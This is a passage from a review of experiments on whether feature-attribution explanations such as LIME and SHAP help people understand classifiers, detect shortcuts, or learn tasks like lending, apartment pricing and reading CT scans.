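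Such a table depends on whether the program can separate the shortcut from its surroundings. Adebayo and colleagues tried several segmentation algorithms on their own images. The algorithms isolated the tag in only 25% of cases and were ineffective for the stripes and the blur. Newer algorithms may do better on tags, but a blurred background is not an object that a program can cut out.

The same idea works for sound. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) looked for concepts that recurred in explanations of which moments in a recording mattered. The classifiers had learned four of five planted correlations as shortcuts. The method described three of these clearly, but it described the fourth, wind, as a continuous sound. It reported no shortcuts in classifiers that had none.

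These methods use local attributions to build something close to a global explanation, similar to the word list that helped people edit hotel reviews. Their success shows that attributions contain information about shortcuts, but not that a person would find it by looking through the maps one at a time.

Auditors can also find hidden dependencies mainly by experiment. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), an AI agent guesses which visual attribute a model relies on, tests the guess, and revises it if the model doesn't behave as predicted. The agent found previously unreported dependencies in widely available pretrained models. These findings came mostly from the experiments, which separated the good guesses from the bad ones.

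### A flaw that nobody planted

The LIME paper also tests a classifier with a real flaw. Ribeiro and colleagues trained it to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, using the "20 newsgroups" dataset, a collection of old online forum posts. It was right on 94.0% of the test posts, partly because it had learned header text and posters' names, but on only 57.3% of web pages about the same two subjects. A second classifier, trained after the researchers had removed many of these giveaways, was right on 88.6% of the posts and 69.0% of the web pages, so anyone who went by test accuracy would have chosen the worse classifier.

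Crowdworkers with no expertise in machine learning saw explanations from both classifiers side by side, for six posts with six words each, and chose the one they thought would do better in the real world. They were good at picking the cleaned classifier, and better still when a program chose the posts. It looked for the set of posts $V$ with the highest coverage,

$$c(V) = \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\exists\, i \in V : W_{ij} > 0\bigr]\, I_j, \qquad I_j = \sqrt{\sum_{i} W_{ij}},$$

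where $W_{ij}$ is the absolute weight of word $j$ in the explanation of post $i$. A word that matters in many posts has a high $I_j$, and a second post with the same words adds nothing. Six well-chosen explanations can therefore cover much more of what the classifier does than six random ones.

Other crowdworkers then tried to repair the worse classifier by marking words it should ignore. After three rounds of marking and retraining, each taking under four minutes, the classifier did much better on the web pages.

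Ribeiro and colleagues already knew about the headers and built the experiment around them, so the attributions did not discover this flaw. But the attributions seem to have made it visible to ordinary people within minutes. Ribeiro and colleagues say that many researchers had published classifiers with the same problem without realising it, and that participants in an earlier study by Groce and colleagues missed it even after looking at many of a classifier's mistakes. However, the LIME experiment had no group that saw only the posts and predictions, so the evidence that people needed the explanations comes from comparing two different studies.

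Unlike most users, the crowdworkers could also compare two classifiers side by side. They could see that one relied on words about religion and the other on scraps of header text, and they only had to say which was better. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) treats this as a different task from finding the wrong reasons behind a single model's decisions. Our moderator has one classifier and no cleaned version to compare it with, so she would have to work out that a highlighted word has nothing to do with whether a review is fake.

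## Can users' ratings, or software, replace a test of understanding?

The experiments described so far had people make dozens of predictions or edits to test what they had learned. An employer could get a quicker answer by asking the moderator whether the highlights help her understand the classifier. A researcher could save money by testing whether the highlights help a piece of software instead. Many claims that attributions improve understanding rest on one of these substitutes or on weaker evidence. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) complain that researchers judge many methods only by looking at a few examples.

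A substitute for a test of understanding is useful if it gives roughly the same result as the test. There is some reason to doubt in advance that ratings or software will do this, because an explanation can be easy to read without being accurate or useful. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats readability, accuracy and usefulness as separate qualities and warns that a persuasive explanation may still misrepresent how the model reached its decision.

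### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil described a kind of overconfidence they called the *illusion of explanatory depth*. People rated how well they understood devices and natural phenomena, such as tides, and then had to explain how those things worked. Afterwards they consistently lowered their ratings. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) reviews this research and notes that the illusion is stronger for causal systems than for facts, procedures or film plots.

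Two of its suspected causes seem to apply to attributions. People who can name a system's parts tend to assume they know how the whole system works, and a list of SHAP scores identifies the parts without showing how they interact. People also overestimate how much they will remember of what they have seen.

To test for the illusion, Chromik and colleagues asked people to act as private lenders on a fictional website. A random forest predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven features. Participants saw 16 loan requests in a table, with cells colored red or blue according to their SHAP scores. They could view other requests, or enter an invented one to see its predicted risk. Forty people did this with a moderator on a video call, and 107 crowdworkers did it alone.

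At each stage, participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. A 4 meant that they understood the relative importance of the features, and a 7 that they also understood individual values and possible interactions. These are the average ratings:

| Stage | With a moderator | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP scores | 4.60 | 4.75 |
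| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting its outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing how well they had predicted | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The prediction test had eight questions. Six asked for the risk of a new loan request, in one of five bands, and two asked which of three requests had the highest or lowest risk. People with a moderator got 2.85 right on average and people online got 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing. An answer in the neighbouring band counted as wrong. In both groups the average answer was a little over one band away from the right one, compared with 1.7 bands for random answers. So people knew something about the model, but less than their ratings suggested.

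In the original psychology experiments, writing an explanation reduced the illusion. Here it lowered the ratings of people who worked with a moderator but made no significant difference for the crowdworkers, who took part online. Taking the test didn't lower ratings in either group. Most of the crowdworkers noticed how little they knew only when they saw the model's real outputs next to their own answers. The crowdworkers had spent an average of 3.8 minutes with the SHAP table, compared with 9.8 minutes for people with a moderator, and were more confident in their predictions.

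It is less clear that SHAP caused the illusion. The crowdworkers rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw any explanation, well above their final rating, and seeing the SHAP scores added only 0.42. Everyone had seen SHAP scores before taking the test, so real learning may have justified that increase. A low mark on a hard test might also discourage people who had rated themselves fairly. The experiment does show that ratings of understanding can stay high until someone shows people their mistakes, which a typical survey doesn't do.

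Training in machine learning may not solve the problem. Kaur and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied data scientists and machine-learning engineers who used interpretability tools. According to Chromik and colleagues, even these professionals took the tools' visual explanations at face value and failed to use them effectively to find problems in the data or the model. If so, experts' praise for a tool in a survey is poor evidence that it helps them find flaws.

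### Preferring the less useful explanation

Even if people rate two explanations too highly, their ratings might show which is better, but they can also favour the worse one. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found such a case in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals, with a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal. The AI was right 75% of the time. For half of the meals, the explanation was four similar meals, and for the other half it was a list of ingredients that the AI had recognised. Neither is a feature attribution, but both explain single outputs.

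In one version of the experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision using its explanation and the meal's true fat content, both of which they could see. In the other, 102 people judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them had the AI's recommendations with explanations.

| Measure | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Trust when predicting the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Trust when judging meals (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
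| Correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Correct judgments when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct judgments when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI mostly preferred the similar meals, while those who judged the meals mostly preferred the ingredient lists. Yet the ingredient lists made the second group much worse at catching the AI's errors. Participants' ratings of how well they understood each recommendation didn't differ between the two explanations. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both versions with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

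They suspect that people who have to predict an AI's output pay attention to its explanations, while people making a decision can ignore them. Eleven other people judged the meals while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the similar meals, as the prediction group had. Talking may have made them reason more carefully, which is a reason for some caution about the think-aloud studies that Bin Rawshan and colleagues used to explain how people read attributions.

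Buçinca and colleagues also conclude that predicting an AI is a poor proxy for deciding with its help. Their prediction task did not detect the difference in how well people caught errors, because people who saw faulty explanations predicted the AI about equally badly with both kinds of explanation (40% and 41%). But participants could still see the explanations during the task, so it did not test unaided prediction. Prediction is also a proxy only if the aim is better decisions. An employer who wants to know whether the moderator understands the classifier can test this directly by asking her to predict its verdicts without highlights.

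Ratings can show whether people find an explanation clear or credible enough to use, and they sometimes reveal a very bad one, as with the placebos shown to the fraud analysts. But ratings did not reliably track correct answers in Hase and Bansal's experiment either, and none of these results supports using them to measure understanding.

### Training a second model on the highlights

Software can at least take a proper test. Pruthi and colleagues wanted to rank attribution methods, which often disagree. When they took the top tenth of the words in each film review, LIME and integrated gradients had only 16% of them in common, compared with 10% for a random selection. Their measure treats an explanation as a lesson from one model, the teacher, to another, the student. (Arora and colleagues also trained a student model, but they used it to produce explanations. Here the student is the one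 that learns from them.) It works as follows:

1. They trained a teacher, BERT, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. It was right on 93.5% of test reviews.
2. They ran the teacher on more reviews and recorded its outputs, mistakes included. Each attribution method then marked the top 10% of the words in every review.
3. They trained a student to reproduce the teacher's outputs from the text alone.
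4. They trained a second copy of the student on the same reviews and outputs, but with the marked words as extra guidance.
5. They gave both students new reviews without any marks and counted how often each one matched the teacher.

If $T$ is the teacher, $S_0$ the student without marks and $S_E$ the student that trained with them, the value of the explanations is

$$P\bigl(S_E(x) = T(x)\bigr) - P\bigl(S_0(x) = T(x)\bigr).$$

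Pruthi and colleagues trained the students to use the marks in one of two ways. If a student had an attention mechanism, which gives every word a weight, they could penalise it when its weights $\alpha_{\text{student}}$ differed from the marked words $\alpha_{\text{exp}}$. The penalty is proportional to $\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_{\text{exp}} \,\|\, \alpha_{\text{student}})$, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Alternatively, they could train the student to predict which words were marked as well as the label.

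The marks can't leak the answer because they don't appear in the test. Pruthi and colleagues checked this with a trick explanation that marked the first tenth of the words in positive reviews and the next tenth in negative ones, so the position of the marks encoded the output.

The table shows the percentage of cases in which students and people matched the teacher. The BERT student trained on 1,000 reviews with the attention penalty. The other student, a BiLSTM (an older, simpler type of network), trained on 4,000 reviews with the second task.

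| Marked words | BERT student | BiLSTM student | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 71.1 | not tested |
| Trick | 82.8 | 77.4 | not tested |
| Random | 90.6 | 75.8 | 75.0 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 77.1 | 68.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 78.8 | not tested |
| Teacher's attention | 93.9 | 78.1 | 69.0 |

The teacher's attention weights and integrated gradients did well with most students, and LIME did worse. The rankings from different students and training methods agreed moderately, with an average rank correlation of 0.52. But some of the gains have little to do with which words the method marked. The BiLSTM student improved by 4.7 points with random marks and 6.3 points with the trick, about as much as with LIME. Neither gain was statistically significant, but they suggest that random marks are a fairer comparison than no marks.

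The last column comes from a small check with 30 crowdworkers. Each studied 40 reviews that came with the teacher's outputs and had some words marked, then predicted the teacher's outputs on 20 reviews without marks. The teacher had misclassified half of the reviews. People who studied random marks scored highest, though none of the differences was significant. If Pruthi and colleagues used an ordinary t-test, their p-value of 0.14 implies that attention marks were somewhere between 14 points worse than random marks and 2 points better. The check therefore doesn't support the ranking obtained with student models, but it was too small to overturn it.

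A student model might gain from highlights that don't help a person, because the training procedure forces the model to use them, while a person can glance at a red word and move on. The model also trains on hundreds or thousands of examples, a task in which a person might lose interest. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' heatmaps likewise helped a small neural network but didn't visibly help people.

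*Learning to Scaffold* (2022) states the method's assumption that a student trained with good explanations should imitate the teacher better than one trained with bad explanations or none. This is a reasonable definition of what is good for that student, but applying it to people needs separate evidence. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen and colleagues point out that Pruthi and colleagues did not try to reproduce the conditions of a human experiment in their automated one, and that the two gave different results. Chen and colleagues' own simulated learners receive the information that a human participant would see, which should at least make the comparison with people easier to interpret.

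A gain for a student model shows that the highlights contain usable information about the teacher beyond its outputs. This is worth knowing before paying for a human experiment, because people can't learn from the highlights if they lack that information.

Later uses of the idea don't always test the student unaided. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) fed attribution maps from large translation models into the attention mechanism of a smaller student model, which translated German, French and Arabic into English. Maps based on attention were again among the most helpful, while integrated gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP gave smaller and less consistent gains.

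But they computed each map from the finished translation, and the student had the map while translating, so the scores in effect measure assisted performance, with a good deal of leakage from the finished translation. They call this an oracle setting and use the scores only to compare methods.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues also trained another network to reproduce the maps. The more accurately this network reproduced the most important scores in a method's maps, the more those maps helped the student. So the ranking may partly reflect which maps suit a transformer, the type of network they used throughout, and there is no obvious reason the same maps should suit a person.

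### A language model as the learner

A language model seems a more natural stand-in for a person because it can read the same instructions, examples and explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) examines a procedure that uses a language model in this role and calls it a simulator. The simulator reads a description of the task, some inputs with a classifier's outputs and, in some versions, explanations of those outputs. It then predicts the classifier's outputs on new inputs, which come without explanations.

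As in Hase and Bansal's test, the classifier had got half of the new inputs wrong, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would score 50%. On several datasets, simulators scored above 70% after reading only the task description and the names of the classes, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. To score 70%, a simulator has to match at least 40% of the classifier's errors, because the inputs the classifier got right contribute at most 50 points. Presumably the same texts mislead both the simulator and the classifier. People may make the same errors too, so a balanced test doesn't completely rule out high scores from people who know nothing about the model.

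Poché and colleagues suggest that the simulators mostly solve the classification task themselves and make little use of the explanations. LIME attributions significantly raised the scores of their main simulator, Qwen-3.5-9B, but the gain was small compared with the variation between datasets and settings. The pattern was similar for two other simulators and reversed for a fourth, Llama-3.1-8B.

One example, which used lists of concepts instead of attributions, shows how little an explanation's content could matter. The classifier labelled short biographies as dentist, physician or surgeon. One method described the concept for "dentist" with words like "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another gave "Scholarship" and "Professor" as a concept that counted against "dentist". The simulator scored 71.2% on average with each method.

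Explanations helped most on a dataset whose labels are hard to tell apart, such as "anger" and "annoyance", where knowing the task is less of an advantage. Poché and colleagues say their results don't prove that simulators ignore explanations. They tested only models with up to 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning. Larger models might use the explanations better, but they would also be better at the tasks.

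The obvious remedy is to replace the class names with labels like "Class 1" and "Class 2". Jalali and colleagues hid feature names from their human participants for a similar reason. The simulator then has to infer what each label means from the examples, and without examples it can only guess. But an explanation can then score well just by revealing the hidden names. Poché and colleagues tried a useless explanation that only named the predicted class, so that "Class 1" came with the concept "surgeon", and it beat every real concept method.

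They did not run this check on attributions, but a highlight on "teeth" could give away a class's name in much the same way. They recommend including such a deliberately uninformative explanation in any test with hidden names, and using several simulators and tasks that are hard to solve from general knowledge.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, from June 2026, reports much larger gains in a different test. Three open language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. A stronger one, GPT-5-mini, saw a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to another question about the same passage, with or without an explanation of the first answer. To compare attributions with explanations in ordinary language, the researchers turned the attributions into sentences with a fixed template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". These are the gains in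 the percentage of answers that GPT-5-mini predicted exactly:

| Explanation | Gain across the three models, in points |
|---|---|
| Most important sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most important word | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Attribution rewritten in fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Model's own justification, written after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Model's own step-by-step reasoning, written before its answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |

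Sentences were much more useful than single words, which often lacked the necessary context. Fluent prose did not help much, so an explanation that reads well may be less informative than a stilted one. The model's step-by-step reasoning helped most.

However, much of that reasoning seems to have provided information about the passage rather than the model. GPT-5-mini gained 24.0 points when it used Llama-3's reasoning to predict Llama-3's answers, and 18.2 points on average when it used the same reasoning to predict the answers of the two other models. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore carried over to the other models. In the terms used for people, this looks more like task knowledge than model understanding.

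The explanations were also in view while GPT-5-mini made its predictions. To test whether they could teach anything lasting, the researchers adapted Pruthi and colleagues' method and trained smaller student models on the larger models' answers, with and without explanations. Only step-by-step reasoning consistently improved the students. For the template attributions, gains on the two tests were correlated weakly or not at all, although each correlation rests on only three models and two overlapping measures. So even when the learner is software, an attribution that helps while it is in view may not help once it is removed.

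Neither of these 2026 papers also gave its test to people, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* leaves open how closely a language model's predictions match human reasoning. Simulators can help researchers screen formats and find leaks in an experiment before recruiting anyone. Researchers could test whether simulators can do more by giving them the materials from experiments that people have already taken part in. For example, a simulator that could stand in for people would have to learn from Colin and colleagues' heatmaps of huskies and wolves but fail to learn from those of foxes.

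## Do users learn the task, even if they do not learn the model?

Our moderator could fail every test of her understanding of the classifier and still have become a better judge of hotel reviews. To find out, her employer would ask her to identify fakes among new reviews without the verdicts or highlights, and compare her with one moderator who had seen only the verdicts and another who had worked alone. She might improve a good deal without learning anything from the highlights, because people get better at many tasks with practice, and a few hundred mostly correct verdicts serve as labelled examples.

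In two of the experiments below, the AI made no mistakes, so anyone who knew the task could also predict the AI. Those experiments can show that people learned the task, but not that they would have failed to predict the AI. Much of the evidence also comes from written explanations or marked-up scans, which may teach people things that a feature attribution can't.

### LIME taught investors to lend badly

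The clearest test with attributions had a discouraging result. In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) asked 607 people without special training to decide whether to invest in borrowers described by ten traits, such as patience and competitiveness. An investment doubled the investor's money if the borrower repaid and lost it otherwise. The borrowers were real people who had already chosen whether to repay.

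Participants made ten decisions alone, then 20 with an AI's prediction for each borrower, and then the first ten again without the AI. In the middle stage, one group also saw LIME scores as coloured bars. Nobody found out during the experiment whether a borrower had repaid. The table gives the percentage of decisions that earned the investor the most money.

| Shown in the middle stage | Before | With the AI | After the AI was gone |
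|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 60.3 | 63.1 | 62.7 |
| Prediction and LIME scores | 60.7 | 57.5 | 56.5 |

LIME scores made people's decisions worse, and the decisions stayed worse after the scores were removed. The main reason seems to be that people gave too much weight to competitiveness, which counted heavily against repayment in the scores. When the AI predicted that one of the most competitive borrowers would repay, people with LIME scores refused to invest 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for people who saw only the prediction. The prediction already took competitiveness into account, so the investors were in effect counting it twice. A borrower can have a large negative score for one trait and still be likely to repay because the other nine outweigh it.

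These investors had learned something true about the model, which did weigh competitiveness heavily and in the direction they came to believe. LIME more than doubled the weight they gave the trait in the last stage. But they became worse at the task, unlike a moderator who learns to spot fakes without understanding the classifier.

Participants did not retain everything the scores showed them. At first they relied most on how agreeable a borrower was, which hardly mattered according to LIME. They gave agreeableness less weight while they could see the bars, then went back to their old habit. Bauer and colleagues suspected confirmation bias, where people hold on to lessons that agree with what they already think.

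A study tested this idea with 153 German real-estate experts. Each expert used sliders to say how much an apartment's city, its balcony and the local share of Green voters raised or lowered the price per square metre. The experts then priced eight apartments with no help, with an AI's prediction, or with the prediction and SHAP scores in euros, and set the sliders again. Their slider settings changed by an average of €166 with no help, €165 with the prediction alone and €299 with the prediction and SHAP scores.

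Bauer and colleagues treat the new belief as a mixture of the old one and the explanation:

$$b_{\text{after}} = a\,b_{\text{before}} + (1-a)\,s,$$

where $s$ is the SHAP score and $1-a$ is the pull of the explanation. According to their regression, an extra euro in the SHAP score moved an expert's final belief by about 30 cents if the score and the earlier belief had opposite signs, and by about 47 cents if they had the same sign. For beliefs that experts held with confidence, the figures were about 15 and 45 cents.

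The experts clearly learned more from scores that agreed with them, but this may not have been a bias. An estate agent who sees a balcony lowering a price has some reason to doubt the score, and it makes sense to learn less from a source that seems mistaken. Bauer and colleagues assume that a rational person would weight both kinds of score equally, which requires trusting them equally. The evidence that confident experts were more one-sided is also weaker than it looks. The asymmetry was significant only for confident beliefs, but a rough test of the difference between the two estimates gives a p-value of about 0.11.

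Finally, each expert priced one apartment in Chemnitz, a mid-sized eastern city whose housing market is very different from those of Frankfurt and Cologne, where the earlier apartments were. Experts who had seen SHAP scores gave average prices of €3,140 per square metre in districts where few people voted Green and €6,092 in districts where many did. The averages for experts who worked without help were €4,752 and €5,231. The €2,952 gap in the SHAP group is more than twice the €1,265 that the SHAP scores had attributed to Green voters in the western cities. Each average comes from at most a few dozen people, and the effect in districts with many Green voters was significant only at the 10% level. Still, this is an example of experts applying local scores far outside the cases those scores described. The estimates did not become significantly more or less accurate.

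### Feedback on a guess

LIME did better when people saw it after making their own guess. In *Tell me more, tell me more* (Förster, Broder and colleagues, 2024), 573 people tried to match Google Street View pictures to Berlin, Hamburg, Tel Aviv or Jerusalem over 11 rounds. After each guess, they saw the answer of a neural network that was right on 88% of its test pictures. One group also saw a LIME overlay marking the parts of the picture that had mattered most to the network's answer, such as the red brick buildings typical of Hamburg.

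People who saw the overlays performed better. Each overlay appeared only after the guess, so it couldn't have helped them identify the city in that picture, and the improvement should come from something they learned from earlier pictures. This is the best evidence here that a feature attribution can teach people a task. Participants who started out knowing less also rated their own learning higher with the overlays.

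Förster and colleagues found that, among the less knowledgeable participants, the gain in performance was explained entirely by how informative they found the feedback. That part of the account is less certain, because the researchers randomised the overlays but not how informative people found them. People may rate the feedback more highly because they are doing well.

LIME helped with cities and hurt with borrowers for several possible reasons. People can recognise a brick facade in the next picture, and may already associate it with northern Germany. A bar beside "competitiveness" gives an investor nothing to check. The Street View players also got a fairly reliable answer after each guess, so they could drop a bad rule, while the investors got no feedback on their decisions. Repeating the investment game with the outcomes revealed would be useful.

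Another option is to teach people before they start. Lai and Tan had suggested tutorials on fake reviews, and in 2020 Lai, Liu and Tan built them, using guidelines from research papers and training examples with a model's explanations. They reported that the tutorials improved people's judgements with and without help during the task, and that tutorials based on simple models were more useful than those based on deep learning. Some of the improvement may have come from the guidelines, which are much more like a textbook than a local attribution.

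### Explanation without a recommendation

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, varied what people saw alongside an explanation. Participants compared pictures of two meals and chose the one with more fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre. The explanations were short sentences such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat." They came from a simulated AI that was always correct, although the researchers told participants it was right "most of the time but not always."

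Each person answered 24 questions about eight nutrition facts. The first question on a fact showed what the person already knew, the second came with some form of help or feedback, and the third tested what they had learned. If someone's score rose, Gajos and Mamykina measured the gain as

$$c = \frac{\text{later score} - \text{first score}}{1 - \text{first score}}.$$

A person who got half of the first questions right and two-thirds of the last questions right would have a gain of 0.33, because she closed a third of the gap to a perfect score. If the score fell, the gain was the change divided by the first score instead.

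Every experiment compared one AI design with two conditions that had no AI. In both of those, people answered and then found out whether they were right, and in one they also read the explanation. These are the average gains:

| What the AI gave | Gain with AI help | Later gain, AI | Later gain, right or wrong only | Later gain, right or wrong plus explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
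| The same, after the person's own choice | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation only | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

In the first experiment, with 251 people, the recommendation and explanation improved immediate decisions, but people learned no more than from being told "Correct" or "Not quite". In the third, with 221 people, participants saw only the explanation and had to work out which meal it favoured. They made better decisions with the AI and learned about as much as from feedback with an explanation. Gajos and Mamykina think that people can skip the explanation when they are given the answer.

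No experiment compared the three AI designs directly, so this conclusion depends on comparing separate experiments. Most participants in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers, and most in the third were paid crowdworkers. That probably doesn't explain the result, because a replication of the third experiment with volunteers produced the same pattern. A more serious difference is that green arrows on the screen pointed to the explanation in the third experiment and to the recommended meal in the other two, so people may have just read whatever the arrows pointed at.

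In the second experiment, 268 participants chose a meal, then saw the recommendation and explanation and could change their answer. Surprisingly, they learned far less than people did from explained feedback (0.121 compared with 0.354), even though the sequence was nearly the same and ended with the same sentence. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may read feedback on their answer more carefully than optional advice, or that participants may have considered only whether to accept the AI's choice.

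It is not obvious how to give people a feature attribution without a recommendation. If the scores have signs, a user can add up the red and blue bars and work out the recommendation, as people did in Bin Rawshan and colleagues' experiments. If the scores have no signs, the user may not know what to do with them, as happened with Lai and Tan's participants when they saw the heatmap without the label. A sentence about avocados works because it states a general fact that answers the current question and also applies to the next meal with avocado, whereas a highlight on "luxury" doesn't state any fact about fake reviews.

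### What wrong explanations leave behind

If people can learn from explanations, they can also learn false things from them. *Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 160 people who classified buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. The advice always named the correct style. GPT-4o wrote the explanations, and one group received explanations whose reasons did not fit that style. Participants classified 12 buildings with their group's kind of help and then six more without any.

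| Help received | Correct with help (%) | Correct afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 51.3 |
| Advice only | 87.9 | 65.4 |
| Advice and correct explanation | 92.5 | 72.5 |
| Advice and wrong explanation | 86.0 | 63.3 |

In Spitzer and colleagues' study, people who had read wrong explanations did nine points worse afterwards than people who had read correct ones. The paper concludes that wrong explanations significantly impaired later work, but the evidence is weaker than that, because the p-value after correction for multiple comparisons was .085 and the 95% interval runs from about 20 points worse to one point better. People who had read wrong explanations did about as well as those who had seen only the advice, and 12 points better than those who had had no AI. The wrong explanations may therefore have deprived people of the benefit of a good explanation, but they did not leave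 people worse off than having no help.

Participants' final descriptions of the three styles show some evidence of confusion. A language model graded the descriptions, and the wrong-explanation group scored 54.6%, compared with 62.4% for people who had seen only the advice (corrected p = .046). The wrong-explanation group did not differ significantly from people who had received no help. Some participants may have learned to recognise the styles from the labelled pictures but picked up a false idea of what distinguishes them.

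A feature attribution can mislead people about the task even when it is accurate about the model. A perfectly faithful heatmap of the husky classifier marks the snow. That helps a developer looking for flaws, but someone who studies the heatmap to learn about animals will conclude that snow distinguishes wolves from huskies. Making attributions more faithful will therefore not help people learn the task well unless the model does the task for good reasons.

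### Learning to read scans

The advice-only group in the architecture experiment improved without any explanation. Two larger experiments with 576 medical trainees offer similar evidence. In *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), the trainees learned to judge from CT scans whether a lung nodule was cancerous. The AI outlined the nodule in green, gave a probability of cancer and listed seven measurements, such as volume and location. These were not attribution scores, because they didn't show how much each measurement contributed to the probability.

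In the first experiment, all 336 trainees attended a lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten cases, then diagnosed 30 more. Trainees who saw the AI's output only in the workshop diagnosed 71.0% of the 30 cases correctly, compared with 67.8% for those who never saw it. Accuracy was 75.5% for trainees who had the AI only while diagnosing the 30 cases, and 81.3% for those who had it both times.

The second experiment, with 240 different trainees, tested how much of the AI's output trainees needed. One group had a workshop in which the AI showed only the outline and the probability. These trainees later diagnosed 82.4% of the last 15 cases correctly without help, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had never had AI. This gain in accuracy was larger than the one with the full measurements in the first experiment (4.7 points compared with 3.2), although He and colleagues write that the effect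 was smaller. The two figures come from different people and partly different cases. Leaving out the measurements did no apparent harm.

He and colleagues conclude that novices can learn from labelled examples without being told why the label applies. That seems right, but the green outline partly served as an explanation by showing trainees where to look, much as a saliency map would. No group saw the probability without the outline, so the experiment can't show how much trainees learned from the labels and how much from the location.

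The largest gain came from using the AI on real cases. A third group had the full output for the first 15 diagnoses and nothing for the last 15. They got 87.7% of the last 15 right, ten percentage points more than trainees who had never had AI. That is a large improvement after 15 cases, and better than the AI's own 83.3% over all 30, so the result needs replication. The trainees had not simply copied the AI, since they disagreed with it in 76% of the cases it got wrong and 14% of those it got right. They were training for medical careers and the top 3% won a cash prize, so they had more reason to study the scans than most crowdworkers have to study meals.

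Learning from the same AI may also make people err on the same cases. He and colleagues calculated how accurate panels of three trainees would be if they decided by majority vote. Panels of trainees who had AI in the workshop were more accurate than panels of those who did not, but they fell slightly further short of what three independent judges would have achieved (6.4 points, compared with 5.1). Using the AI during diagnosis reduced this shortfall.

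In *Benefits of Machine Learning Explanations* (2025), 458 people predicted the next symbol in a fixed but slightly noisy sequence over 80 trials, and any AI support ended after 40. People whose AI explained its predictions learned faster than those who had unexplained predictions or no AI, and they recovered better when the support ended. The benefit was much smaller on harder sequences. The abstract does not describe the explanations as attributions, so the result is better evidence about explanations in general than about attributions.

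### Should people have to think first?

Gajos and Mamykina's results suggest that making people think before they see an answer could help them learn, but asking for a first guess isn't enough. In their second experiment, people guessed first and learned nothing extra, even though Buçinca and colleagues had found that the same step reduces overreliance. Thinking first doesn't seem to be necessary either. Spitzer and colleagues' advice-only group and the trainees who used AI on their first 15 scans could see the AI's answer while they decided, and both groups did better afterwards than people who had had no AI.

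Participants in Arora and colleagues' experiment and in *CoAX* already guessed first throughout their training, and most still gained little lasting knowledge of the model. Guessing first can make people pay attention to an attribution, but it can't teach them a rule that the attribution leaves out.

In 2024, Buçinca and colleagues proposed changing the explanation as well. Their system predicts what a person is likely to choose and explains why the AI's choice is better. In an experiment with 628 people, these contrastive explanations improved independent decisions more than explanations that only justified the AI's answer, without making assisted decisions less accurate. The moderator might see, "The praise probably makes you think this is fake, but the guest complains about a slow lift, and fake reviews rarely mention small faults." This explanation corrects a particular mistake and gives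 her something to look for next time.

That is very different from a list of word scores. The system needs a good model of its user's mistakes, and the advice about small faults has to be true of hotel reviews in general. Contrast alone may not be enough. Gajos and Mamykina designed their sentences to favour one meal over the other, but people still learned nothing extra from them when they also saw a recommendation. Any design that demands effort may also help some people more than others. In the explanation-only condition, people who said they enjoy hard thinking had an average later gain of 0.388, compared with 0.255 for the rest.

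Researchers studying chatbots now test what people can do once the help is removed. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), people worked on fractions with or without GPT-5, and those who had it lost it without warning. In the second experiment, people who had used the chatbot's version of the task solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for the others. Liu and colleagues gave everyone a pretest, counted how often people gave up, and removed a sidebar from the control group's screen so that both groups lost something.

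None of this involved attributions, but an experiment on highlights could copy the design. It would need a longer gap before the test. Liu and colleagues' last problems came at the end of a session that lasted about 15 minutes, and Gajos and Mamykina's participants typically finished all 24 questions in six minutes. Gajos and Mamykina, Spitzer and colleagues, and He and colleagues all leave open how long the learning lasts.
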